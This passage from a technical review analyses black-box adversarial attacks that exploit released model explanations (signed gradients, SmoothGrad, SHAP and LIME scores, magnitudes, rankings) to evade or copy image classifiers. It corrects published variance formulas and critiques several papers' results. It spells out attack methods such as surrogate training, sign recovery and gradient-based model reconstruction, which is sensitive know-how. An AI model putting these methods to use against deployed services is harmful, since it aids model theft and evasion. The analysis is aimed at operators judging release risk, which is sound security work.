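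(1/B) · [ λ²(n + 1)|g|² + 4λ(1 − λ)(g·e)² ]

The second term appears to be wrong. Working through the same assumptions gives:

(1/B) · [ λ²(n + 1)|g|² + λ(1 − λ)( (n + 2)(g·e)² + |g|² ) ]

This correction is an original calculation and not a published result, so the steps follow. For a small nudge, one direction contributes u_b(u_b·g) to the estimate, and the mean squared length of that contribution is the mean of |u_b|²(u_b·g)². Write u_b as w + m, where w = √λ·u is the random part and m = √(1 − λ)·e is the fixed part. After multiplying out, every term with an odd number of w's averages to zero, which leaves five:

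- |w|²(w·g)² averages λ²(n + 2)|g|².
- |w|²(m·g)² averages nλ(1 − λ)(g·e)².
- 4(w·m)(w·g)(m·g) averages 4λ(1 − λ)(g·e)².
- |m|²(w·g)² averages λ(1 − λ)|g|².
- |m|²(m·g)² equals (1 − λ)²(g·e)².

The squared length of the average estimate is λ²|g|² + 2λ(1 − λ)(g·e)² + (1 − λ)²(g·e)². Subtracting this from the total gives the corrected formula for the variance.

The slip is in the appendix, which treats six products as equal, each with two random factors and two explanation factors. Only four are equal. In another, the two random factors multiply each other to give |w|², which averages λn and accounts for the missing n. In the last, the two explanation factors multiply each other, which leaves a term in |g|².

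A two-feature case can be checked by hand. Let the gradient and the explanation both be (1, 0), with λ = ½ and a single direction. The estimate is then ½ · ((u₁ + 1)², (u₁ + 1)u₂). Its entries have variances of 1.5 and 0.5, which total 2. The corrected formula gives the same total, while the published one gives 1.75.

*Guided evolutionary strategies* (Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a similar search in which the guiding direction has a random coefficient instead of a fixed one. As another check, applying the paper's identity for the fourth moment of normal noise to a version of the attack with a random coefficient gives the same cross term, with its factor of n + 2.

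The paper's qualitative claim still holds, because both formulas agree at λ = 0 and λ = 1, and in both the variance falls steadily as the attacker relies more on the explanation. But at λ = 0.9 with a perfectly aligned explanation, the published formula puts the variance 19 per cent below that of blind search, and the corrected one only 10 per cent below. Neither reduction could produce the tenfold saving in queries that Quan and colleagues report for the most revealing explanations.

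### Why success levels off

The gap is most likely due to the scale of the noise. Noise with a length of 388 overwhelms an explanation with a length of 1, but noise with a length of 1 does not. The table shows the cosine between the attacker's estimate and the gradient for both noise lengths, with n = 150,528 and λ = 0.9. The values for the long noise use the corrected variance, and those for the short noise use the formula from Cheng and colleagues.

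| Cosine of the explanation with the gradient | Noise of length 1, 10 directions | Noise of length 1, unlimited directions | Unit-variance noise, 10 directions | Unit-variance noise, unlimited directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.0086 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.0083 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.10 | 0.0082 | above 0.999 |

With unit-variance noise, even a perfect explanation barely improves on blind search's 0.0082. The bias is also harmless, because at λ = 0.9 the average estimate stays within about 3 degrees of the gradient for any explanation.

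Both results reverse when the noise vectors are short. The average estimate becomes (λ/n)g + (1 − λ)(g·e)e, where the first coefficient, λ/n, is about 0.000006 and the second, 1 − λ, is 0.1. Unless the explanation e is almost perpendicular to the gradient g, the estimate points almost entirely along e. If the explanation's cosine with the gradient is 0.5, the estimate's cosine also stays at about 0.5, however many samples the attacker averages.

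The perturbation limit means that a biased attack direction also caps the success rate. On a model that is roughly linear near the input, a path with a cosine of 0.5 to the gradient has to be twice as long as a path along the gradient. If an image would change class after an L2 change of 0.8 along the gradient, the biased path needs 1.6, which exceeds a limit of 1.25 however many queries the attacker makes. The attack therefore succeeds only on images close to a decision boundary, and these change class early.

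In the soft-label test, the transfer attack succeeded on 26.7 per cent of images with SmoothGrad and 23.3 per cent with integrated gradients after 1,000 queries, and neither figure had changed after 4,000 or 8,000. The search without an explanation had a lower success rate but was still improving. In the hard-label test, where the L2 limit was ten times as large, success with both explanation methods kept rising, which would be expected if a looser limit leaves room for a less direct path.

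This pattern suggests that the experiments used much smaller noise than the appendix assumes. The appendix sets the noise variance to 1 "without loss of generality", but this choice affects the attack because the explanation is fixed at length 1. The main text gives no value for the variance, which it writes as ε, the same symbol it uses for the perturbation limit. Anyone repeating the test has to choose a noise scale and report it, because unit-variance noise would make even a raw gradient wrongly appear almost useless to an attacker.

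### Choosing the weight

A fixed λ of 0.9 is also a weak choice. Cheng and colleagues calculate the best weight for a guiding direction from its cosine with the gradient, the number of features and the number of random directions. With 150,528 features and ten random directions, the best attack ignores the guiding direction if its cosine is below about 0.0026 and uses it alone if its cosine is above about 0.011. If an explanation with a cosine of 0.1 is the guiding direction, using it alone works better than mixing it with random directions unless the attacker uses more than about 760 of them per step.

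The cosine is unknown, so they estimate it from the slope along the guide and the slopes along ten random directions, and they update the length of the gradient every ten steps. In their experiments, the guide is the gradient of a different image classifier that the attacker already owns. Against a ResNet-50 network, the same architecture that Quan and colleagues attacked, the search without a guide needed 673 queries on average and succeeded on 99.6 per cent of images. Giving the guide a fixed weight of one half cut the queries only to 635 and lowered success to 98.7 per cent. The calculated weight cut them to 265 with no loss of success. (The success rates are much higher than those of Quan and colleagues partly because the L2 limit is about ten times as large.)

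The best weight fell during the attack because the guide became less accurate as the input moved. Maheswaranathan and colleagues saw a similar pattern on simple quadratic functions, where their search followed the biased gradient at first and then moved into random search. They suggest that switching from one to the other at the right moment would probably work too. An attacker who did this with an explanation would get the fast start and avoid the ceiling.

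Quan and colleagues' own results provide some evidence of this. They also ran Cheng and colleagues' method guided by explanations. With SmoothGrad, this version started more slowly than the transfer attack but overtook it by 8,000 queries, at 33.3 per cent against 26.7 per cent.

The weighting problem is harder when the service returns only labels. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, criticise earlier hard-label attacks for setting the weight by trial and error. One of their two methods gives the guide and each random direction a weight of +1 or −1, which takes one query per direction. By their formulas, on a 32 by 32 colour image with 200 directions, a perfect guide would yield a cosine of only 0.07, because it gets no more weight than any random direction. The same attack without a guide reaches 0.20. Their other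 method uses extra queries to measure the slope along the guide, and would reach a cosine of 1 with a perfect guide. Ma and colleagues take their guides from other classifiers, not from explanations, but the formulas depend only on the cosine.

An operator who tests a planned release with λ = 0.9 alone will therefore tend to underestimate a capable attacker.

### The surrogate attack

Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM return signed or positive maps that point in a very different direction from the gradient. If Grad-CAM marks a dog's head with a smooth blob, following the map means brightening or darkening the whole head, which does little to the prediction. The surrogate attack uses the map as training data instead:

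1. The attacker sends an input to the target and records the predicted label t and the explanation e.
2. The attacker runs the same input through a surrogate model and produces its explanation ẽ with the same attribution method, which the attacker therefore has to know.
3. The attacker adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce a combined loss, L_pred + α|e − ẽ|, where L_pred measures disagreement about the label and α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of matching the explanation.
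4. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to build the adversarial example.

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) gives the same two-part loss as the general form of explanation-guided copying. The label alone rules out few surrogates, because very different models can label the same picture a dog. An explanation adds as many as one constraint per feature. If the target's explanation marks the dog's head, a surrogate that matches both the label and the explanation probably relies on features similar to the target's. The surrogate also has a gradient for every pixel, which the map does not.

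That reasoning is weaker for Guided Backprop. Its maps depend little on the model's weights, so a surrogate could match them and still differ from the target. Quan and colleagues nevertheless report that, under soft-label access, the surrogate attack with either Guided Backprop or Grad-CAM needed two to three times fewer queries than the attack without explanations. Under hard-label access, they claim an improvement only for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

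The soft-label results do not fully support their advice to prefer the transfer attack whenever the explanation resembles the gradient. With SmoothGrad, which they class as close to the gradient, the surrogate attack succeeded on 60 per cent of images after 1,000 queries, more than twice the share for the transfer attack. The hard-label results are consistent with the advice. An attacker can try both attacks, so a test should include both.

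The paper's formula for L_pred is probably a misprint, which matters to anyone reproducing the method. The formula is the surrogate's score for label t minus its highest score for any other label, so minimising it would train the surrogate to disagree with the target. According to the text, the loss penalises the surrogate only when t does not have the highest score. That requires the opposite difference, cut off at zero.

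The paper also describes the attack's last step in two different ways. In the introduction, the attacker generates adversarial examples from the surrogate's gradient. In the methods section, the attacker instead runs the sampling attack after training, which searches by querying the target itself and is described in the next section. The attacker queries the target mainly to train the surrogate in the first version, but also to search in the second, so the same query budget could cover quite different work.

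Quan and colleagues did not run the surrogate attack with LIME. Training the surrogate requires knowing how a small change in its weights would alter its explanation, and they state that the explanation loss for LIME is not differentiable in those weights. LIME fits its simple model in a separate step, so ordinary training code cannot propagate gradients from LIME's scores back to the surrogate's weights.

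This looks more like a practical obstacle than a lasting protection. If the attacker fixes the patches and the altered copies in advance, the coefficients of a weighted linear regression are a linear function of the surrogate's outputs, so they are differentiable in the surrogate's weights. This approach would fail where LIME first selects a handful of features, because the selection changes abruptly. Quan and colleagues did not try it, but they used a simpler method in their separate experiments on copying models. They trained the copy to match the predictions of LIME's simple model, which an attacker can evaluate on any number of altered images without sending more queries.

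*Cutpurse* (2026) describes another attack, an earlier one called Autolycus, which targets decision trees, logistic regression and other classical models. The attacker starts from sample records, changes the features with the highest LIME or SHAP scores and asks the target model to label the altered records. These labelled records gradually form a training set for a surrogate model. Because Autolycus can use LIME scores, the missing LIME result in Quan and colleagues is no reason to think LIME is safe.

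### An attack with SHAP values

SHAP is also missing from their tests, and a more recent paper only partly fills the gap. Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, compare a SHAP-based attack with the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack that changes every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the model's loss:

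x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

The SHAP attack changes only the minority of pixels that are nearly black or nearly white and have SHAP values of large magnitude. The suggested threshold is two standard deviations. The attack brightens the dark pixels and darkens the bright ones, each by ε times the magnitude of its SHAP value. At the suggested starting strength, a pixel at the threshold changes by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule is based on plots in which pixels of medium brightness had SHAP values close to zero, so moving a pixel towards medium brightness should remove its influence.

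According to the written description, pixels that support the predicted class should move towards the middle and pixels that oppose it should move to the extremes, but the printed rule uses only the magnitude of the SHAP value and moves both kinds towards the middle. If the experiments followed the printed rule, the attack does not need the signs, and a service that released only magnitudes would still reveal all the SHAP information the attack uses.

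| Images | Size of the model | Misclassified, gradient sign | Misclassified, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | about 76,000 parameters | 52% | 73% |
| Cats and dogs | over 66 million parameters | 98% | 89% |
| Handwritten digits | 450,000 parameters | 34% | 60% |
| Faces of women and men | about 76,000 parameters | 69% | 98% |

The gradient attack used for comparison is a stronger, iterative version that recalculates the gradient after each small step. The SHAP attack did better than it on the three small models and worse on the only large one. Mollard and colleagues attribute the SHAP attack's advantage to gradient masking, where the gradient of the loss becomes too small or erratic to be useful. They observed that the gradient attack sometimes made the model more confident in the right answer, which fits that explanation. But they did not try a gradient attack on the raw class scores,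 which do not flatten out as the loss does when a model is almost certain, so the SHAP attack may have done better only because the gradient baseline was weak.

They also matched the strength of the two attacks by eye, without a common L2 or L∞ limit. On three of the four datasets, the gradient attack could change each pixel by up to 0.2, a fifth of the full range. The rates show that SHAP values can guide an attack, but not that SHAP works better than gradients at equal perturbation.

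More importantly for a service operator, this is a white-box attack, as Mollard and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker needs access to the model and enough sample data to calculate the SHAP values. Mollard and colleagues do not count queries. If a service returned a SHAP value for every pixel, an outsider could apply the rule after one request, but they do not test this.

### Does a raw gradient end the black-box setting?

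An attacker who receives the raw gradient is arguably no longer carrying out a black-box attack. Ma and colleagues define white-box attacks as those that rely on the target's gradients with respect to the input, and Cheng and colleagues make the same distinction. A service that returns a signed gradient gives the attacker this information. The attacker can use it to run projected gradient descent, the standard white-box attack, which follows the same loop as the blind search but takes each step along the true gradient. This requires one request per step and no random directions.

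Quan and colleagues did not include this attack in their comparison. Their transfer attack gives nine-tenths of its weight to noise that an attacker who has the true gradient does not need, so their success rates for raw gradients probably understate the danger.

The attacker may also be able to copy the model. Besides the single query that exposes a linear model, *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm for neural networks with one hidden layer of rectifier units. The gradient of such a network is constant within a region of inputs and jumps when a hidden unit switches on or off. The jump equals that unit's weights, apart from the sign. The attacker finds the jumps by binary search along a line through the input space, then solves a set of linear equations to find the signs.

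For a network with h hidden units, the algorithm needs on the order of h log h queries, regardless of the number of input features, n. An attacker who sees only the model's output needs at least on the order of n × h. The proof requires the hidden units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, and it does not cover deeper networks. For those, Milli and colleagues trained copies to match the observed gradients, which reduced the number of queries by orders of magnitude on two standard image collections. They conclude that a company offering standard saliency maps through an interface "would effectively give up the underlying model".

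Rescaling each returned gradient by a different constant would interfere with the algorithm for networks with one hidden layer, because subtracting one rescaled gradient from another no longer isolates a single unit. But an attacker with soft-label access could restore the scale by using two queries to measure the slope along the returned direction.

The raw gradient is still worth including in a study of black-box attacks, because the attacker has to pay for each request and the operator can limit how many it answers. The returned gradient may also be for a different output from the one the attacker is trying to change. Quan and colleagues describe explanations of the logit, the raw score for a class before the model converts scores to probabilities, while their attack tries to lower the probability. In a two-class model, the probability depends on the difference between the two logits.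 If the gradients of those logits are equally long and perpendicular, the gradient for the predicted class has a cosine of only 0.71 with the gradient of that difference, which is the one the attacker needs. If the service explained both classes, the attacker could remove this error by subtracting one gradient from the other.

Showing that a raw signed gradient of the right output helps an attacker is close to restating what white-box access means. An operator concerned about evasion can reject this release format without an experiment. Experiments are still needed for SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, because they give the attacker something related to the gradient, and the difficulty of the attack depends on how closely related it is.

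## Attacks that use magnitudes or rankings without signs

Absolute values are a poor guide to the direction of a perturbation, but an attacker can focus the search on the features with the largest values and learn the signs from the model's outputs. Quan and colleagues use this approach in their third attack, the Explanation-Guided Sampling Attack.

### The sampling attack

The attack estimates the gradient in the same way as the blind search but draws its trial directions differently:

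u_b = √λ · u + √(1 − λ) · |e| ⊙ u

Here u is a list of normally distributed random numbers, |e| is the magnitude-only attribution, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Entry i of the trial direction is therefore uᵢ times (√λ + √(1 − λ)|eᵢ|), so features with larger scores get larger random nudges on average. Each uᵢ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the explanation affects the size of a nudge but not its direction.

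The attacker recovers the missing signs from the pair of queries on either side of the input, weighting each direction by the difference between the two scores, as in the blind search. If raising a feature lowers the score, trials that raise it tend to get negative weights, which reverse their directions. Over many draws, each entry of the estimate averages the true gradient entry times the square of the factor in brackets. That square is positive, so every sign is correct on average.

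The four-feature example, with gradient (3, −2, 1, 0) and displayed magnitudes (3, 2, 1, 0), shows this in eight queries. For simplicity, λ is 0 and each uᵢ is +1 or −1. If a direction and its reverse count as one, there are four possible trial directions.

| Trial direction | Measured slope | Direction times slope |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1, 0) | 6 | (18, 12, 6, 0) |
| (3, −2, 1, 0) | 14 | (42, −28, 14, 0) |
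| (−3, 2, 1, 0) | −12 | (36, −24, −12, 0) |
| (3, 2, −1, 0) | 4 | (12, 8, −4, 0) |
| Average | | (27, −8, 1, 0) |

The average has the right signs and a cosine of 0.93 with the gradient, compared with 0.429 for the magnitudes used as a direction. (With only four features, the attacker could simply measure every slope with the same eight queries. The method is useful when there are too many features for that.)

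Under hard-label access, the attack determines the sign from which side of the decision boundary each trial lands on. The average still has the correct signs because the scaling factors are positive. In one of the paper's two descriptions, the surrogate attack also ends with this search. Quan and colleagues do not specify which magnitudes it uses then, though the surrogate's gradient would be a natural choice.

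### How much the magnitudes save

The saving depends on how unevenly the gradient is spread over the features. Suppose that 1 per cent of the features in a 224 by 224 colour image, or 1,505 of them, account for half of the squared gradient. Ten random directions confined to those features capture on average 10/1,505 of that half, so the expected squared cosine is about 0.0033. Ten directions spread over the whole image give 10/150,528, or about 0.000066. With the same 20 queries, confining the directions therefore makes the squared cosine 50 times as high and the cosine about seven times as high.

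Real gradients may be less concentrated. The next table repeats the calculation for normally distributed gradient entries, assuming the displayed magnitudes are exact. The savings apply while the attacker uses far fewer directions than there are features to search. The last column gives the cosine that the average approaches with unlimited queries.

| Where the attacker searches | Reduction in queries | Highest cosine |
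|---|---|---|
| All features equally | None | 1.00 |
| All features, in proportion to magnitude | 3 times | 0.77 |
| Largest 10 per cent | 4.4 times | 0.66 |
| Largest 1 per cent | 8.5 times | 0.29 |

Searching only the features with the largest magnitudes makes faster progress at first but limits how closely the search direction can match the gradient. At a cosine of 0.29 with the gradient, the path to the decision boundary is more than three times as long as the path along the gradient, and may exceed a tight L2 limit. An attacker could start with the largest features and add others later.

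When the nudges are proportional to the magnitudes, the number of queries falls by a factor equal to the kurtosis of the gradient entries, which is their average fourth power divided by the square of their average square. The kurtosis is 1 if every entry has the same size and 3 for a normal distribution, and it rises as a few entries become dominant. Quan and colleagues report that under soft-label access the attack cut queries by a factor of three to five for gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, about what a moderately uneven gradient would produce.

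However, their formula cannot produce that saving with the settings they give for the transfer attack, where λ is 0.9 and the attribution has length 1. No score can exceed 1 with these settings, so the factor that multiplies uᵢ lies between 0.949 and 1.265. The variance of one feature's nudges is therefore at most 1.78 times that of another's, and the saving by the measure used here cannot exceed a factor of 1.78, however concentrated the gradient is. If the gradient's entries are normally distributed, the saving is only about 0.1 per cent. Smaller noise helped in the transfer attack, but it would not help here because u multiplies both terms.

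The experiments therefore probably used a larger scale for |e| or a smaller λ, but the paper reports neither for this attack. Anyone who reproduces the formula with an attribution of length 1 could wrongly conclude that magnitude-only explanations are harmless. A fair test should try several scales for |e|, and also λ = 0, where the scale does not affect the direction.

### The covariance argument

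Quan and colleagues justify the attack by comparing it with a search that uses signed scores. That search draws its directions as √λ · u + √(1 − λ) · u′e, where u′ is a single random number. Its covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together, is:

Σ = λI + (1 − λ)eeᵀ

The entry for two different features i and j is (1 − λ)eᵢeⱼ. Its sign determines whether the two features tend to move together or in opposite directions, so the attacker cannot calculate it from absolute values. The diagonal entries are λ + (1 − λ)eᵢ², which need no signs. Quan and colleagues keep the diagonal and set everything else to zero:

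Σ* = λI + (1 − λ)diag(e²)

They then prove that this distribution is the closest to the signed search among normal distributions in which the features vary independently. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ.

The proof is sound, but the attack does not use this distribution. Because the same u appears in both terms of the attack's formula, the variance of entry i is actually:

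λ + 2√(λ(1 − λ))|eᵢ| + (1 − λ)eᵢ²

The published covariance lacks the middle term. It would be correct if the attacker drew two independent random lists. For an attribution of length 1 on a 224 by 224 colour image, a typical score is about 1/388, so at λ = 0.9 the missing term is about 2,300 times as large as the last term. The error does not harm the attack, because the missing term also grows with the magnitude of the score and concentrates the search more strongly on the important features.

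More seriously, the search closest to the signed search may not be a useful attack. With the same image size, λ = 0.9 and normally distributed scores, Σ* has a divergence of about 0.0029 from the signed search, and so does a blind search with the same total variance. The result identifies the best variances by this measure but does not show that using them saves any queries. The result also does not cover attackers who learn the signs during the search and use them in later draws.

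The argument also depends on low-scoring features having small gradients. This fails for integrated gradients when a feature equals its baseline, and for Grad-CAM and LIME, which do not score each pixel separately. Quan and colleagues found only limited improvement with Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backprop. A misleading map does not exclude any feature from the search as long as λ is above zero.

### The cost of learning signs

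An attacker with soft-label access can also test the highest-scoring features. In the four-feature example, nudging a and b separately in both directions takes four queries and reveals slopes of 3 and −2. A step based on those two slopes has a cosine of 0.964 with the gradient, the same as a signed list of the top two features would give.

Knowing the magnitudes also lets the attacker test several signs at once. If the attacker increases all four features by the same small amount, the measured slope is 2, and only 3 − 2 + 1 gives that total, so one pair of queries reveals every sign. This is the same calculation as with a known sum of attributions, but it uses a measured slope instead of the sum. It therefore does not require completeness, but the magnitudes must match those of the gradient.

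The precision of the replies limits this method on images. A probability rounded to six decimal places has about a million possible values, so one reply can reveal the signs of at most about 20 features. Learning 150,528 unrelated signs would therefore take at least 7,500 replies, even if the attacker knew every magnitude exactly. If each reply shows only whether the class has changed, the attacker would need at least 150,528 replies.

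*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) studies how many queries an attacker needs without an explanation. It first considers an idealised service that reports how many of the gradient's signs a guess gets wrong. Any method guaranteed to find all n signs then needs at least n/log₂(n + 1) queries, and n queries are always enough. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the lower bound is about 8,750. But a real model's score depends on the gradient's magnitudes as well as the number of wrong signs. The bound does not cover an attacker who already knows those magnitudes and can use them to work out the signs from the score.

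Their soft-label attack, SignHunter, works as follows:

1. The attacker guesses a sign for every feature and measures the model's loss after moving the input in that direction.
2. The attacker flips all the signs and keeps the change if the loss does not fall.
3. The attacker does the same for each half of the features, then each quarter, and continues down to single features.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that a complete run is at least as effective as the fast gradient sign method, provided that the slope can be measured accurately from small changes in the input. For the same image size, their limit for a complete run is 524,288 queries, more than the 150,529 needed to flip signs one by one. In practice the attack usually succeeds much sooner. Against an undefended classifier of handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.3, it succeeded on every image after an average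 of 12 queries. On small colour photographs under an L2 limit, it used about 692 queries on average and failed on 21 per cent of images, compared with 32 per cent for the fast gradient sign method.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also used this attack on an ImageNet classifier trained to resist adversarial examples made with other models. The classifier's error rate rose from 26.7 per cent on clean images to 40.6 per cent after 20 queries and 90.8 per cent after 1,000.

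Liu and colleagues cite a finding that the signs of the top 20 to 30 per cent of gradient entries are often enough for an attack. This finding comes from a separate white-box test in the SignHunter paper, in which Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly kept the correct signs for the true gradient's largest entries and chose the other signs at random.

An attacker could use a magnitude-only attribution that tracks the gradient to find the gradient's largest entries. On a 224 by 224 colour image, however, the top 30 per cent is about 45,000 features, so testing each one would still take many queries. Testing them in groups takes fewer, but the attacker cannot tell from magnitudes which features have the same sign. If half of a group should go up and the other half down, flipping the perturbation's sign for the whole group can leave the score almost unchanged.

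Liu and colleagues call this gain cancellation. They found that, among the largest 2 per cent of gradient entries, runs of the same sign averaged about one pixel in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers. For single-pixel runs, they estimate that a search by repeated halving needs 16 or 17 steps per run, while their grouping method needs about one. The top 2 per cent of the example image is about 3,000 entries, which implies roughly 50,000 steps for the halving search and 3,000 for theirs. An attacker with a magnitude map and soft-label access could test those entries one at a time with about 3,000 queries. The magnitudes would therefore help most when the alternative is an inefficient search. These are rough counts for recovering the signs at one point, and an attack often succeeds with fewer.

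The paper's theory is less informative about how many random guesses are needed. One theorem gives a number of random sign vectors that should be enough to find one with a chosen cosine to the gradient. For a 32 by 32 colour image, a cosine of 0.1 and a 50 per cent chance of success, the formula gives 1.5 × 10¹³, but the paper prints 1.5¹³, which is about 195. The theorem is also false for some gradients, although it is stated for all of them. If only one feature had a nonzero gradient, every vector of plus and minus ones would have a cosine of 0.018 or −0.018 to the gradient, so none could reach 0.1.

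Using only labels and no explanations, the version of Liu and colleagues' attack that chooses its own block size succeeded on 55 per cent of ImageNet images within 50 queries, 66 per cent within 100 and 97.5 per cent within 1,000. Like Quan and colleagues' tests, it targeted a ResNet-50, but it had a looser limit on changes to the image. Each value could change by up to 0.05, which amounts to an L2 change of 19.4 if every value changes that much. Quan and colleagues used L2 limits of 1.25 and 12.5. Under a loose per-pixel limit, an operator may gain little by hiding magnitudes, because the attacker can succeed without them.

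### Attacks that use rankings

A ranking can guide the same restricted search as a list of magnitudes. To get the 50-fold saving in the idealised example, the attacker needs to know which features are in the top 1 per cent, but not their scores. Replacing the scores with a ranking by absolute value therefore does not weaken this attack.

*XSUB* (Vu, Lai and Nguyen, 2024) uses a ranking to replace features instead of estimating a gradient. The attacker requests explanations for several images from another class and selects the image with the highest single score, called the "golden sample". The attacker then requests an explanation of the image under attack and replaces its top K pixels, in order of importance, with the top K pixels of the golden sample.

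Each new image takes one request because the attacker prepares the golden sample in advance and does not search after seeing the result. This count excludes any queries spent tuning the settings, and Vu and colleagues do not say how many images they examined to find each golden sample.

The attack needs signed scores to rank the pixels and scores that are comparable between images to choose the golden sample. Vu and colleagues rank pixels by their highest signed score, so the top pixels most support the current prediction. In a ranking by absolute value, a top pixel might oppose the prediction, and replacing it could strengthen that prediction. If the service divided each image's scores by the largest one, every candidate golden sample with a positive top score would tie at 1. The attacker could pick one at random, but the paper does not compare golden samples with random ones.

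Two settings control the strength of the replacement:

x′ = x − αδₓ + βδ_G

Here δₓ holds the selected pixel values of the original image, δ_G holds those of the golden sample, and both are zero elsewhere. The paper's text describes the case α = β = 1 as a plain replacement, but the formula gives a different result if the important pixels are in different places in the two images. It then blackens the original's top pixels and adds the golden sample's values at other positions, so it can change up to 2K pixels.

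On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour images, changing one pixel succeeded on 10.30 per cent of images at the lowest amplification and 79.62 per cent at α = 100 and β = 1. With K = 90, α = 1 and β = 3, the attack succeeded on 96.01 per cent of images, but it changed almost 9 per cent of the pixels in each image, and the changes are visible.

The high success rates probably depend on invalid pixel values. Vu and colleagues scale pixels to between 0 and 1, then standardise them by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They do not mention clipping the result to the valid range. If the replacement comes before standardisation, a mid-grey value of 0.5 becomes about −49 at α = 100 and β = 1, and only original values below about 0.01 could remain valid. If the replacement comes afterwards, a value one standard deviation above the mean becomes nearly 100 standard deviations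 below it, while black is only about 2.4 below.

In the first case, changing one mid-grey pixel gives an L2 change of about 86, compared with 55 for turning an entirely black image of this size white. An ordinary image file cannot hold such values, although a service that accepts raw numbers might accept them. At this setting, clipping would turn almost any pixel black, so the amplification would have no further effect. The setting with K = 90 is less extreme, but tripling a golden-sample value above one third still takes it out of range. Until someone repeats the experiment with clipping, 79.62 per cent is not a reliable success rate for a service that accepts ordinary images. Operators should check the range of incoming values in any case.

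Vu and colleagues say they attacked only images that the model had classified correctly, 9,806 in total. But the model's accuracy was 82 per cent, which would leave only about 8,200 of the 10,000 standard test images.

Vu and colleagues also state that SHAP has no access to the target model. That is true of the general version, which needs only the model's outputs. But they used DeepExplainer, which needs the model itself because it passes contributions backward through the network's layers. The attack is still black-box if the service runs DeepExplainer and returns the scores, but an outsider who receives only predictions could not run DeepExplainer on the target.

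Vu and colleagues compare their attack with an earlier method, EG-Booster, which they say achieves an evasion rate of only 28.87 per cent against black-box models. In *EG-Booster*, Amich and Eshete (2021) give a similar number, 28.78 per cent, as the average increase in the evasion rate when they added EG-Booster to existing attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits. Those attacks included four white-box methods. The average increase was 6.23 per cent for an undefended CIFAR-10 model and 5.41 per cent for a defended one. If 28.87 is a miscopy of 28.78, Vu and colleagues compared their attack's total success rate on CIFAR-10 with an increase on a different dataset, which does not show that their attack is better.

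EG-Booster also depends on signs. It revises an adversarial example made by another attack, using LIME or SHAP scores to add changes to features that support the correct class and remove changes from features that oppose it. Absolute values would not separate the two groups, so the attacker would have to test the features with further queries. Amich and Eshete designed EG-Booster for developers who want to test a model before releasing it and who run LIME or SHAP themselves.

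An earlier study, *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021), tested the same idea of changing only features with positive scores. Doing so lowered the accuracy of the attacked models by a further 13.4 per cent on average. On a dataset with binary features, the attack completely evaded almost every model. A binary feature can only be flipped, so the attacker does not have to choose a direction. If the scores have no signs, the attacker still has to find out whether flipping the feature helps, which takes one query per feature when the service returns probabilities.

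## How attack success changes with the form of explanation

Quan and colleagues appear to be the only researchers who have compared attacks on the same classifier using signed scores, magnitudes and no explanation. They attacked the standard image classifier ResNet-50, trained on the ImageNet photo collection and undefended. The soft-label test was untargeted, with an L2 limit of 1.25, and the hard-label test was targeted, with a limit of 12.5.

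The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when the service returned plain gradients as explanations. The transfer attack used the signed gradients, and the sampling attack used their magnitudes.

| Test | Queries | Signed | Magnitude-only | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-label | 1,000 | 76.7% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Soft-label | 4,000 | 76.7% | 23.3% | 10.0% |
| Soft-label | 8,000 | 83.3% | 46.7% | 20.0% |
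| Hard-label | 1,000 | 61.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Hard-label | 4,000 | 98.3% | 8.5% | 5.1% |
| Hard-label | 8,000 | 100% | 55.9% | 18.6% |

In both tests, attacks were more successful with 1,000 queries and signs than with 8,000 queries and no signs. Removing the signs therefore greatly delayed these attacks but did not stop them. In the hard-label test, magnitudes did not help at 1,000 queries and helped very little at 4,000, but they tripled the success rate at 8,000. A tester with a budget of 4,000 queries would have concluded that absolute values are safe to release.

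The late jump probably comes from how success is counted in a hard-label attack. The attacker gradually reduces the distance to the original photo, and an image counts as a success only once that distance falls below 12.5. A modest lead in distance may therefore not show in the success rate for thousands of queries, until many images cross the threshold at about the same time.

### SmoothGrad and integrated gradients

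The pattern is less tidy for the other two methods that stay close to the gradient.

| Test | Queries | SmoothGrad, signed | SmoothGrad, magnitude-only | Integrated gradients, signed | Integrated gradients, magnitude-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-label | 1,000 | 26.7% | 17.7% | 23.3% | 6.7% |
| Soft-label | 4,000 | 26.7% | 27.1% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| Soft-label | 8,000 | 26.7% | 48.6% | 23.3% | 33.3% |
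| Hard-label | 1,000 | 68.8% | 1.7% | 23.8% | 1.7% |
| Hard-label | 4,000 | 96.6% | 5.1% | 57.6% | 6.8% |
| Hard-label | 8,000 | 98.3% | 32.2% | 76.3% | 32.2% |

Under soft-label access, magnitudes overtake signed scores within 8,000 queries for both methods. This happens because the bias caps the transfer attack's success under a tight perturbation limit, while the sampling attack, which has to learn the signs, starts slowly but keeps improving. Signed scores stay ahead in the hard-label test, probably because its perturbation limit is looser. Signed SmoothGrad does about as well as the raw gradient in that test but far worse in the soft-label test.

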